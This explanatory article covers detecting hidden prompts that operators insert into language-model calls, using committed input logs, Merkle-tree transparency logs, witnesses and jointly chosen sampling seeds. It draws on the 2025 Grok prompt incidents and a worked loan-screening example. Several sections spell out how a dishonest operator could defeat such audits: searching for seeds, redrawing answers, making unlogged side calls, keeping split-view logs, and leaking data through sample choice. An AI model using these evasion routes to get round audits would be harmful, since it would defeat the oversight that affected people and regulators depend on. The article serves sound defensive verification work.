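# Detecting hidden inputs to AI systems with input logs, committed seeds and re-execution

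## What a hidden input is and what a record can show

A large language model takes in text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. Most people use a model that runs on a company's servers. When they send a question, the company's software builds a longer input around it and gives that to the model. The user sees the question and the answer, but not the rest of the input.

The operator, the party that runs the model, can say that the model received one input while feeding it another. A hidden input is anything that the operator feeds to the model but leaves out of the record of the call. It can be as short as one sentence. To catch it, a verifier can run the same model again on the recorded input and check whether it produces the recorded output. This re-execution is useful only if the operator fixed the record before the first run and could not change it afterwards.

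The operator knows everything about the call. It usually wants to keep the model confidential, and an honest operator also wants an easy way to prove its honesty. The person who relies on the output (a patient, a loan applicant, an official reading a summary) knows only what they sent and what they got back. They want assurance that the answer came from the process the operator described, but they can rarely run the model themselves. The verifier, which might be an auditor or a regulator, sees the record and has whatever access to the model the operator grants. It wants evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word.

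An operator is also a group of people, some of whom may not know what the others are doing. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. It counts employees among the likely culprits and singles out executives, who can often override security controls. It focuses mostly on poisoned training data. Adding a hidden input takes far less effort, because anyone who can edit the text on its way to the model can insert a line and delete it a few hours later.

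### One model call as a function

A single call to a model has this form:

output = F(weights, input tokens, sampling settings, seed)

The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, produced by training. They stay the same between calls until the operator installs a new version. The input tokens are the words and word fragments that the text is cut into, each represented by a number. The whole sequence of tokens the model receives is its context. It normally starts with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the operator, followed by the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies. Markers in the text label the source of each part, but the operator's software also writes those markers.

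From the context, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits. The sampling settings govern how the software turns them into a choice, and the most important setting is the temperature, T. As Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, set out, a token with logit zᵢ gets the probability

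pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "approve" with a logit of 2 and "refuse" with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, "approve" has a probability of about 0.73. At temperature 0.5, this rises to 0.88, because a lower temperature shifts probability towards the token with the higher logit.

The software then picks a token using the seed, a number from which a program derives all its seemingly random choices. In one common method, the software derives a number between 0 and 1 from the seed, adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order, and takes the first token at which the running total exceeds that number. If the number is 0.60, the total passes it at "approve" (0.73), so the model writes "approve". Running the software again with the same seed gives 0.60 again. The software appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

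With all four arguments fixed, F should return the same output every time. Correct runs on real hardware differ slightly, and engineers might call these differences honest noise, but the logic is easier to follow if we treat F as exact.

### Where an unrecorded input can enter

Every hidden input arrives through the second argument, the input tokens, and the system prompt is the obvious place to put one. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current Claude model, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it doesn't publish. This isn't improper, but a reader of the published prompt can't tell what a particular conversation contained.

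Middleware, software that handles requests in transit, often sits between the user and the model. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for attaching signed receipts to model outputs, describes layers that add default values, rewrite prompts and inject policy instructions. Much of this is routine. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Codex CLI, a coding tool from OpenAI, automatically injects prompts at the end of a turn to keep the model working towards a goal. A tool could use the same mechanism to inject any other text.

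Tool results and retrieved documents are a third route for hidden inputs. When a model requests a web search or a database entry, the operator's software fetches the material and pastes it into the context. Before the material reaches the model, someone can change a figure, remove an inconvenient document or add an instruction. A record that lists the query but not the returned text will look complete, even though it can't show these changes.

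The least obvious place to hide an input is in the model's own earlier turns. In an ordinary chat, the software sends the whole conversation back to the model as text with each new message, including the model's past replies. An operator can therefore insert a remark the model never made, such as that it had already found the applicant's payslips unconvincing, and the model will continue from that remark.

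Reading the logs more carefully doesn't help much in finding hidden inputs. *CascadeLedger* (2026) tested this on cascades, systems that try a small model first and pass harder queries to a larger one. It included deliberately faulty systems that secretly used information they should not have had, such as a larger model's answer before its release. Each one left an ordinary-looking trace. In a harder round, where the influence of the hidden information was compressed, delayed or reduced to a single bit, the three checkers that did not test the effect of changing that information detected none of the faults. These faults were planted in routing decisions, which are very different from secret prompts in a commercial chatbot, but the same difficulty applies there because an unlogged input leaves nothing in the log to find.

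### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that someone made an unauthorised modification to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and circumvented the company's code review. xAI did not publish the exact change or say who was responsible. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company gave this explanation only after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day.

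Users were the first to notice the chatbot's replies about a "white genocide" in South Africa, which appeared under posts on unrelated topics (Fortune, 2025). People had asked about a streaming service's name, video games and baseball (Newsday, 2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested the chatbot with a photo from a dog show and the question "is this true?", and got an answer about South African farmers. She reasoned that chatbot answers normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points, so somebody had probably hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far too often.

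If she was right, people discovered the instruction because it mistakenly took effect even when they weren't asking about South Africa. They would have had much less to notice if it had been limited to that topic.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. That record failed within two months. In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic material, and the Grok team, in a thread that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, traced the problem to an update of an "upstream code path" on 7 July. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and lasted 16 hours, as NDTV reported. Among the instructions it blamed was one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text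 does not appear in the history of the published prompts. He criticised the manual process by which xAI updated them. Whatever the reason, the public had a record of Grok's instructions, the record was wrong, and nobody could have learned that by reading it.

### Tamper-evidence, hashes and commitments

Tamper-resistance makes an alteration hard to carry out. A safe provides it, and so does a rule that two people must approve each prompt change. xAI's code review was such a measure, and someone went around it. Tamper-evidence means that someone can detect an alteration afterwards, even if nothing prevented it. A foil seal on a medicine bottle won't stop anyone from opening it, but a buyer can see that the seal is broken. Against an operator, tamper-evidence is the more realistic aim, because the operator controls its own servers.

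The basic tool is the hash, a short value that a program computes from data of any length. Guan uses a standard function called SHA-256, whose result can be written in 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown text from its hash except by guessing.

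A loan form, for example, has only a few fields, so an outsider could guess its contents by hashing every plausible form and looking for a match. To prevent this, the operator adds a salt, a long random string, to the text and hashes the two together. The operator gives the resulting hash, called a commitment, to the verifier and keeps the text and salt private. When the operator later reveals both, the verifier recomputes the hash, and a match shows that the text is the one the operator committed to. A commitment can also cover the model. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing model providers, the provider publishes a hash commitment to its reference model at deployment, which ties the provider to one set of weights without disclosing them.

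A commitment fixes the operator's claim about the input, but it doesn't establish that the model received that input and nothing more. Guan says explicitly that a signed link between a request and an output does not prove the absence of hidden prompts or hidden retrieval. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) makes the stronger assertion that the computation used exactly the committed input, but this assertion depends on a signature from the environment that runs the model, and so on trust in that environment. Re-execution closes the gap differently, by testing the claimed input against the output.

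### A loan application, run twice

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The bank is the operator, an auditor working for the regulator is the verifier, and the applicant is the person who relies on the result. The bank has declared that the model sees only the application form and a fixed prompt: "Assess income, debts and payment history. Answer approve or refuse." Someone at the bank has added an instruction to refuse anyone from the harbour district, and the record omits it.

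1. Before the call, the bank commits to the weights, the declared prompt, the form, the temperature and the seed. It sends the commitments to an append-only log, one in which nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed.
2. The model runs on the declared text plus the secret line. Without the line, "approve" would have had a probability of 0.73, as in the earlier calculation. The line pushes it down to 0.27. The seed yields 0.60, so the model writes "refuse".
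3. The bank records this output and sends the applicant a refusal. The two have to agree, or the auditor will be checking an answer that nobody received.
4. Some time later the auditor selects this call. The bank reveals the committed data and the salts, and the auditor confirms that the hashes match.
5. The auditor runs the declared model on the recorded input with the recorded seed. The probability of "approve" is 0.73, the seed again yields 0.60, and the model writes "approve".

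The recorded output was "refuse". The bank can't now produce a prompt that contains the secret line, because that prompt's hash would not match the log. If the bank had logged the line, the auditor would have read it.

The timing in step 1 matters because the model still refuses 27% of the time with the declared prompt. A bank that could choose its seed after the event would need about four tries, on average, to find one that made the refusal look legitimate.

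Specifying the input also takes more care than the example suggests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the exact revisions of the model and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and a hash of the template that formats the chat, because formatting alone can change the tokens. The paper cautions that even this record doesn't guarantee an identical replay.

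### What follows from a mismatch

The scheme supports one inference. If the model, sampling settings, seed and recorded input are fixed, and they do not produce the recorded output, then either something unrecorded affected the output or the computation was not run as declared.

A match on one call shows that the recorded input is enough to explain the output, but a hidden line may still have been present. For example, a milder secret line might lower the probability of "approve" only from 0.73 to 0.65. With a draw of 0.60, the model writes "approve" either way, and the re-run finds nothing. The re-run would reveal the line only when the draw fell between 0.65 and 0.73, which happens in roughly one such call in twelve. In the other eleven, the applicant gets the answer that the declared process would have given, which makes the loophole less serious. Longer answers also make a hidden line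 easier to detect, because each token is another chance for the two runs to differ.

A mismatch doesn't show what the hidden input was, or even that there was one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking a provider's outputs against a trusted copy of the model, considers two hypotheses. Either the provider followed its specification and the runs differ only by benign numerical noise, or it deviated in some way, such as by using the wrong weights or a different temperature. A hidden input would count as a deviation because it changes the logits, but so would an honest mistake. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled. It went undetected for weeks, during which the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Rinberg and colleagues see it as a benefit that the same check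 flags both attacks and malfunctions.

This means that the bank's auditor opens an investigation at the first mismatch. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the two sides need to agree on a procedure for escalating disclosure that reliably ends by attributing the discrepancy to either technical error or malice. At the bank, the procedure might start with re-runs of other applications from the harbour district and go on to the code that assembles the prompt.

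## Logging the input before the call

In the loan example, the bank sent its commitments to the log before the model ran. If it could write the entry afterwards, the auditor's re-run would prove very little, because the bank could record an input chosen to fit the output it already had.

### Searching for an innocent prompt

Suppose that, before logging anything, the bank runs the model with the secret line about the harbour district and gets "refuse". The draw from the seed was 0.60, so the bank needs an innocent prompt under which the probability of "approve" is below 0.60. The declared prompt gives 0.73. The bank can try thousands of other wordings, such as "Assess income, debts and payment history with caution" or "Assess debts first", until one gives 0.58, and then log that one. The auditor later runs it with the recorded seed, gets "refuse", and finds nothing wrong. If the bank had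 promised the regulator a single fixed prompt, it couldn't reword the prompt for each applicant, but it could still search through variations in the rest of the input, such as how it transcribes the form.

A long answer makes it much harder to find an innocent prompt, because the prompt has to produce every word of the answer. Other kinds of after-the-fact evidence are easier to fake. Rinberg and colleagues describe checks that compare fingerprints, which are short summaries of a model's internal calculations. A dishonest provider can write any text, run it through the model and compute matching fingerprints. Such a check shows that someone could reconstruct the calculation from the text, but not that the model wrote the text.

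Logging the input before the call stops the bank from choosing which input to record after seeing the output. The bank makes one entry for the input before the call and a second for the output after it, and the second refers back to the first. The bank's own clock can't establish this order, because the bank sets it, so someone else has to hold the hash of the first entry before the model starts.

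Even then, the bank could run the model in private until it found a prompt that produced the output it wanted, log that prompt and then make the official call. This only works if the bank already knows the seed, so it must not learn the seed until the input is in the log.

### What an entry has to contain

An auditor can repeat a call only if the log entry records everything the output depends on. If a field is missing, the operator can change its value later.

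| Field | What the operator could do without it |
|---|---|
| The exact token sequence, after the software has applied the chat template | Log the user's messages and slip in a line while adding the template's markers |
| Hashes of the weights and of any adapters (small add-on sets of weights that change a model's behaviour) | Train the instruction into an adapter and leave the prompt clean |
| The version of the code | Blame a mismatch on a software update |
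| The sampling settings | Claim whichever temperature makes the output fit |
| A commitment to the seed | Claim whichever seed makes the output fit |
| The index of the call | Present one entry as the record of two calls |

The code version matters because small differences in software can change the result of a re-run. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of Ollama, a program for running models, which in some cases doesn't draw a random number when its filters leave only one candidate token. If the verifier's software does draw one there, the two runs use different random numbers from that point on, and the same seed gives different tokens.

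The token sequence belongs in the entry because a tokenizer can often split the same sentence in more than one way, and two sentences that look identical on a screen can contain different characters. Token sequences need little storage. At four bytes per token, a context of 10,000 tokens takes up 40 kilobytes, which the operator can keep itself while sending the log only a 32-byte hash.

Both sides also have to format the entry identically, since a stray space changes the hash. Guan's AEX, the scheme for signed receipts, first converts each request to a standard form of JSON, a common text format for structured data, so that spacing and field order don't affect the hash. One of its settings also records which of the listed fields were absent. Without that record, middleware could add a field that the original request didn't have, and the commitment would still match. Similarly, if a call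 used no adapter, a log for re-execution should record that explicitly instead of leaving the field blank.

### Linking the user's request to the logged input

The applicant sent the bank a form, but the log holds a commitment to a much longer sequence, with the bank's prompt and the template's markers around the form. The applicant wants to know that this sequence contains their form unaltered.

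Guan proposes a chain of signed receipts for this. Say the bank's gateway adds the declared prompt to the form, and a second program then removes the applicant's name. Each program signs a receipt with two commitments, one to the request it received and one to the request it passed on. A verifier then checks that

1. the first receipt starts from the request that the applicant actually sent,
2. each later receipt starts where the previous one ended,
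3. the last receipt ends at the "effective request", the version that the operator claims to have executed, and
4. every signature comes from a party that the verifier has decided to trust.

The same rule about which fields count applies at every step, so a program in the middle can't loosen it undetected. AEX allows commitments that cover only some fields, and the other fields can change without breaking the chain.

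The chain lets an outsider follow routine rewriting, but Guan's caveat about hidden prompts still applies. A program that runs after the last signature can add a line without signing it. If the party that issues the final signature is dishonest, the chain shows only that this party signed it. Guan tested a prototype on a local simulator, so there is no evidence yet of how the scheme would perform in a commercial service with dozens of programs between the user and the model.

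Re-execution could test the step that the signatures miss only if the last commitment covered the tokens themselves. AEX commits to the JSON request, before the software applies the template.

### Private prompts

Few operators will publish their prompts, and no bank may publish its customers' loan forms. The log therefore holds only salted commitments.

In AEX the salt is an optional nonce, a random value that the client sends with the request. Each entry needs a fresh nonce because identical requests would otherwise get identical commitments. An observer could then tell that two applicants had sent the same form, even without knowing what was in it.

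If the bank commits to each part of the entry separately, with its own salt, it can open the prompt to an auditor looking for hidden instructions without opening the applicant's form. But the auditor needs the whole entry to re-run the call.

A bank that loses a salt can no longer open the commitment, so it could discard a salt to avoid a check and claim the loss was an accident. The auditor can't tell the difference. The rules need to specify in advance that an entry the operator can't open counts as a failed check.

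### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

The simplest append-only log is a hash chain. The operator hashes the first entry, and then hashes each new entry together with the hash before it:

h₁ = H(e₁), hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, which could be just a 32-byte commitment, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If the bank later changes entry 3, h₃ changes, and so does every hash after it. But the bank can recompute the whole chain in seconds, so the chain protects only the entries up to the latest hash that somebody outside the bank holds.

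A chain requires long proofs. To show that entry 3 belongs to a chain of one million, the bank has to hand over every later entry, nearly 32 megabytes in all. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) replaced the chain with a tree. They estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

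Their design builds on the Merkle tree, in which the software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and carries on until a single hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify much the same tree for public logs of website certificates, the digital documents that let a browser check that it has reached the real site. They illustrate it with seven entries:

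```
                root
              /      \
            k          l
          /   \      /   \
         g     h    i     j
        / \   / \  / \    |
        a b   c d  e f    |
        | |   | |  | |    |
entry   1 2   3 4  5 6    7
```

Entry 1 hashes to a, and a and b together hash to g. Before hashing, the software puts a 0 in front of an entry and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

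Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to know whether entry 4 is in the log. The bank supplies the entry and three hashes, c, g and l, which together form an inclusion proof.

1. The auditor hashes entry 4 to get d.
2. Hashing c with d gives h.
3. Hashing g with h gives k.
4. Hashing k with l gives a root, which the auditor compares with the one it holds.

If they match, entry 4 is in the tree, and the auditor has confirmed this without seeing any other entry. Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels can hold 1,048,576 entries, so with a million entries an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

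The auditor also wants to know that the bank has only added to the log. A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the auditor wrote down the root, k, when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The bank supplies l, the auditor hashes k with l, and the result should be the new root. If the bank had altered any of the first four entries, the result would not match. Most pairs of sizes need a few more hashes (going from three entries to seven takes c, d, g and l), but the number never exceeds log₂ n, rounded up, plus one. For a million entries that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

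Logging takes little computing power. Using 2009 hardware, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other machines did the signing.

A tree protects an entry only after someone has inserted it. Crosby and Wallach trust the client, the party that submits an event, to behave correctly only while inserting it, and they accept that a malicious client could insert garbage. Here the client is the bank, which is also the suspect. It can insert a false input by the correct procedure, and the tree will preserve it. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, a project that publishes software for such logs, separates checking that the log's operator has behaved from checking that the entries are safe to rely on. It warns that people often do some of the checks and believe they have done them all. For model calls, an auditor checks the entries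 by re-execution.

### The inference ledger and the model ledger

Rinberg and colleagues suggest two such trees for a company that serves a model. Each leaf of the "inference ledger" is the record of one call, and each leaf of the "model ledger" is a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. Whenever the inference server loads an input, an output or a model into memory, it hashes the item and looks for it in the right ledger. A dedicated logging device holds the key that signs the hashes.

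A separate model ledger lets thousands of calls refer to the same entry for the weights, and the company can't later swap in a different file under the same version name. If the server refuses any input that isn't yet in the inference ledger, each input must also be logged before the model runs on it.

A compromised server could skip that check. Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose that every system that refers to a ledger entry keep its own copy of the hashes it has seen and periodically check that they are still in the ledger. An attacker would then have to break into many systems at once to change past entries undetected.

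They proposed this but did not build it. Their design defends against an attacker who has taken over a company's inference server and is smuggling out the weights. They assume the company is honest and runs the logging device. When the company is the suspect, many independent systems under its own management give little protection, so some of the copies have to be kept outside its control.

### Different logs for different people

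An operator can keep two trees, showing the regulator one in which entry 4 contains the declared prompt and the applicant's lawyer another in which entry 4 contains something else. Each tree is internally consistent, so both the regulator and the lawyer get valid inclusion and consistency proofs every time they check. They can detect the deception only by comparing roots.

Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log can do this to Certificate Transparency, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach instead require clients to immediately send the auditors every root they receive, so that somebody will notice if two roots conflict.

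This comparison becomes routine with witnesses, independent parties that watch the log and sign its roots. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, a witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the roots it signed before. An honest witness that has signed a root from the regulator's tree will therefore refuse one from the lawyer's. It doesn't need to see any prompts, because a consistency proof contains only hashes. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, users check for signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum, before they trust an inclusion proof.

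A larger quorum makes it harder for the operator to keep two conflicting trees, but easier for outages to stop logging. Suppose there are five witnesses and every root needs four signatures. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. The operator could therefore keep two trees undetected only if three of the five were dishonest. But if two witnesses are offline, nobody can log anything.

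A signature from one witness means only that this witness has seen no conflict. Its first signature means even less, because the witness has no earlier root to compare. If the regulator and the lawyer rely on entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each group of witnesses a different tree.

Waiting for witnesses also delays the model's answer. The bank could collect a second's worth of entries, publish one root, wait for the signatures and then run the whole batch. Or it could start each call as soon as the log service returns a signed receipt and let the witnesses sign later. The second option is faster, but it leaves a short period in which the bank and the log service, acting together, could replace an entry.

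Outside checks have found faults in certificate logs. In July 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) reported that some data was missing from one of Cloudflare's new logs and that Cloudflare had withdrawn its request to have that family of logs accepted. Google's Chrome team had passed the problem on to Cloudflare, and a member of that team replied that the credit belonged to Andrew Ayer. Nobody alleged malice, and Cloudflare did not yet know the cause.

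### Calls that never reach the log

These measures protect only the entries that are in the log. Every proof can verify even if half of the calls are missing, because a hash cannot reveal a call that nobody logged.

The bank could exploit this most simply by sending forms from the harbour district to a second copy of the model that keeps no log. A better method would be to make two calls for each of these applicants. The bank logs the call with the declared prompt and sends the applicant the answer from the call with the secret line. The auditor's re-run will match the logged output. The applicant's letter won't, but someone has to compare the two to find out. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief using the same method, logging the outputs that the model would have produced while sending out something else.

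The bank can also cheat without a hidden input. It runs the declared prompt several times, with a new seed each time, and logs only a call that ends in a refusal. If each call has a 27% chance of refusal, five calls produce at least one refusal 79% of the time. The logged entry is accurate and will pass any re-run.

The bank can also put the instruction in an earlier, unlogged call. It asks another model to summarise the form and emphasise late payments, then pastes the summary into the main call. The log records exactly what the main model received, but not the instruction to emphasise late payments.

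**Numbering the calls.** The log service can give each call the next number before the call starts. A bank that makes five attempts at a loan decision then has to account for five numbers. It might claim that four of the calls crashed, which does sometimes happen. But their inputs and seeds are already in the log, so the auditor can run them and see what they would have produced. If most of them would have approved the loan, the auditor has reason to suspect that the bank discarded those results to get a denial.

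Numbering the calls doesn't reveal a call that was never given a number. To detect one, the auditor needs a total from a source other than the log. If the bank posted 12,000 decisions in a month and the log has 11,400 calls, the auditor can ask about the difference of 600. This comparison requires each call to produce a countable result, such as a loan decision, so it doesn't work for a chatbot's casual conversation. It also fails if the bank makes two calls for one decision and logs only one of them, because the totals still match.

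**Blocking unpaired outputs.** Rinberg and colleagues assume a rule that no message may leave the data centre unless it has a matching input in the log. A gateway between the servers and the outside world would enforce it. This stops the crude way of hiding inputs, which is to run a second copy of the model without a log, provided that the copy's outputs have no other way out. For example, an employee could bypass the gateway by reading the answer off a screen and typing it into a letter. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that there are no such side channels.

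To stop the bank from making two calls and logging only one, the gateway has to compare the outgoing text with the logged output, not just find an input for that text. The gateway also has to be outside the operator's control. If the bank's own engineers can reconfigure it, it protects the bank from intruders but does little for the applicant.

**Receipts for users.** Certificate Transparency gives evidence to the people who have a reason to use it. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to provide one is evidence against the log. The designers also hope that browsers will eventually refuse any certificate without a log entry, which would force issuers to log every certificate. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, from the internet standards body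 IETF, generalises the receipt to any kind of signed statement, although it discusses only software supply chains.

A bank could print a receipt on each decision letter, signed by the log service, with the call's number and a commitment to the output. An applicant whose letter disagrees with the log would then have proof of the mismatch. The law could also treat a refusal without a receipt as invalid, as a browser would reject an unlogged certificate. AEX has a small version of this rule. A client can mark the signed record as required, and a service that can't supply it should return an error instead of an answer.

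Widespread falsification is likely to be caught even if few people check their receipts. If 1% of applicants check, and the bank can't tell who will, a bank that issues 300 false receipts has a 95% chance of being caught at least once. With five false receipts the chance is about 5%, so an operator that interferes rarely, against a few chosen people, can reasonably expect to avoid being caught.

The bank might also give the same receipt to two applicants with identical forms. Including a random value chosen by each applicant in the commitment prevents this. The random value doesn't stop the bank from calling the model five times and logging only one of the calls, because the receipt for the logged call is genuine.

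Receipts also require an outside user. If the bank asks the model which branches to close, the answer stays inside the bank and no outsider holds anything to compare with the log. To detect such a call, a verifier would need some control over the machines, such as a tap on their network connections.

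## Committing the random seed

Even if the log contains every input, the bank may still control the seed. A bank that can choose its seed can make a dishonest call pass the auditor's re-run, or keep drawing answers until it gets one it likes.

### From a seed to a token

Suppose the bank's prompt now allows three answers. For one applicant, the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.5, "refuse" 0.3 and "refer" (to a member of staff) 0.2. The software needs a rule that turns these probabilities and a seed into one answer.

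The method starts by making a fresh random-looking value for each position in the answer. Rinberg and colleagues write this value as H(seed ‖ i), the hash of the seed joined to the position number i. Anyone with the seed can compute the value for position 40 without generating the 39 before it, so a skipped draw, like the one in Ollama, can't change the values used at later positions.

The loan example used inverse-transform sampling:

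```
u = a number between 0 and 1, computed from H(seed ‖ i)
total = 0
for each token t, in a fixed order:
    total = total + p[t]
    if total > u, return t
```

Suppose u is 0.62. The running total is 0.5 after "approve", which is below u, and 0.8 after "refuse", which is above it, so the software writes "refuse". It would do the same for any u from 0.5 up to 0.8. Those values make up 30% of the range from 0 to 1, so "refuse" comes up 30% of the time.

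Gumbel-max sampling gives every token its own random number and picks the highest score:

```
for each token t:
    u[t] = a separate number between 0 and 1, computed from H(seed ‖ i)
    g[t] = −ln(−ln u[t])
    score[t] = ln p[t] + g[t]
return the token with the highest score
```

| Token | p | ln p | u | Noise g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
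| refuse | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.70 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
| refer | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.25 | −0.33 | −1.94 |

"Refuse" has the highest score, so the software writes "refuse". The formula for g produces noise from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly its assigned probability. This requires the logarithm of p, which Rinberg and colleagues include in their text but leave out of their printed pseudocode. Software that copied the pseudocode would approve this applicant 39% of the time instead of 50%.

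Karvonen and colleagues multiply the Gumbel noise by the temperature and add it to the logits, which picks the same token as dividing the logits by the temperature before adding the noise. They report that most modern inference programs, including vLLM, use Gumbel-max because it runs faster on graphics processors. Rinberg and colleagues report that Ollama and Hugging Face's software use inverse-transform sampling. The two methods can pick different tokens from the same seed, so the sampling settings in the log have to include the method.

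### Searching for a seed

Suppose the bank runs the model with the secret line about the harbour district, gets "refuse" and posts the letter. It now needs a seed under which the declared prompt also gives "refuse". Each seed has a 30% chance of working, so the search takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, tries on average. The bank doesn't have to rerun the model for each try, because the probabilities stay the same and only the draw changes.

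For a longer answer, one seed has to reproduce every token. The chance that a random seed does this is the product of the tokens' probabilities under the declared prompt. This is easier to calculate in bits of surprise. A token with probability p has −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half gives one bit and a probability of one in a thousand gives about ten. The answer's total is the sum of its tokens' bits, and finding a seed that reproduces an answer with b bits takes about 2ᵇ tries.

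A 100-token answer that averages one bit per token therefore takes about 2¹⁰⁰ tries, or 40 trillion years at a billion tries per second. An answer with 40 bits in total takes about 18 minutes at the same speed. Length alone doesn't protect the applicant, because a long refusal letter with standard wording may contain very few bits of surprise.

The search takes little compute if the log allows a freely chosen seed for each position. The bank finds a seed that gives the right first token, then one that gives the right second token, and so on. If every token has a probability of one half, each position takes two tries on average, so the whole 100-token answer takes about 200.

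### Drawing until an answer suits

The bank can also choose among several genuine runs of the declared prompt, as it did when it made five calls and logged only one. Some products offer repeated runs as an ordinary feature. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a setting called `n` for the number of answers to generate from one input. This is harmless for getting ten drafts of a letter, but it would also let the bank generate ten loan decisions and report only a refusal.

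Choosing among several draws gives the bank less power than a hidden input. If an output has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is at most n × p. The choice can therefore multiply the output's probability by at most n, which is log₂(n) bits of influence. Two draws give at most one bit, and 1,024 draws give at most ten.

In a close decision where a single draw has a 30% chance of returning "refuse", ten draws give the operator a 97% chance of getting at least one "refuse". A company could also generate ten summaries of its own accident report and pick the most flattering. But if the declared process would produce a particular sentence only once in a billion runs, even a million draws give the operator only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it.

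Rinberg and colleagues also worry that a thief who can draw repeatedly and choose among the random samples can use the choice to send data. For example, the thief could draw answers until the hash of one ends in the next ten bits of the stolen weights. Every answer sent this way looks like normal output from the model.

### Taking the choice away from the operator

The log should accept a single seed for each call, and the software should expand it to all positions with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Rinberg and colleagues suggest computing H(K, seed), where K is a random key and H is a secure hash such as SHA-3. They also advise using a long seed. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer could search in seconds. Using one seed per answer prevents the position-by-position search, but the bank can still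 search for a seed that fits a one-word verdict.

**Joint coin-tossing.** Committing to the seed before the call doesn't help much if the bank picks the seed, because it can try out seeds in private and commit to one it likes. Somebody else has to contribute to the choice:

1. The bank logs the input. It also picks a random number a and logs a salted commitment to it.
2. The auditor picks a random number b and sends it to the bank and the log.
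3. The bank computes the seed as H(a ‖ b) and runs the model.
4. At the audit, the bank reveals a and its salt. The auditor checks the commitment, recomputes the seed and re-runs the call.

For example, suppose the bank and the auditor each choose a digit, and the seed is the last digit of their sum. If the bank commits to 7 and the auditor then sends 5, the seed is 2. The auditor couldn't aim for 2 without knowing the 7, and the bank couldn't either, because it committed before it saw the 5. If the auditor had sent 5 first, the bank could have picked whichever digit gave the seed it wanted. As long as one side picks at random and keeps to the order, neither can control the result.

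The applicant, rather than the auditor, could supply b. Rinberg and colleagues advise companies not to let users set seeds, since a user may be working with a thief inside the company. Hashing b with the bank's secret number largely addresses that concern, because the applicant contributes to the seed without choosing it.

*VeriLLM* (2025), a system in which many computers share the work of running a model, uses a related method to decide which parts of the work to check. Each computer first posts a commitment to its results. A hash of all the commitments is then the public seed that selects which positions to check. Under this formula alone, the last computer to post could see the other commitments and vary its own until it liked the selection. The coin toss above avoids this because the auditor's number comes last, and the auditor sends it without having seen the bank's.

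A verifiable random function has a secret key and a public key. The holder of the secret key can compute the output for any input, along with a short proof that the output is correct. Anyone can check the proof with the public key, and only one output per input will pass.

The log service could hold the secret key. When the bank logs an entry, the service applies the function to the entry's hash and returns the result as the seed, along with the proof. The bank can't work out the seed in advance because it doesn't have the key, and the service can't choose the seed because only one value will pass verification. The service has to publish its public key before the first entry arrives. Otherwise, it could generate keys until it found one that produced a seed the bank wanted.

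If the bank held the key itself, it could compute the seeds for thousands of trivial variations of the input and log the variation that led to "refuse". It could do the same if the log service secretly helped it.

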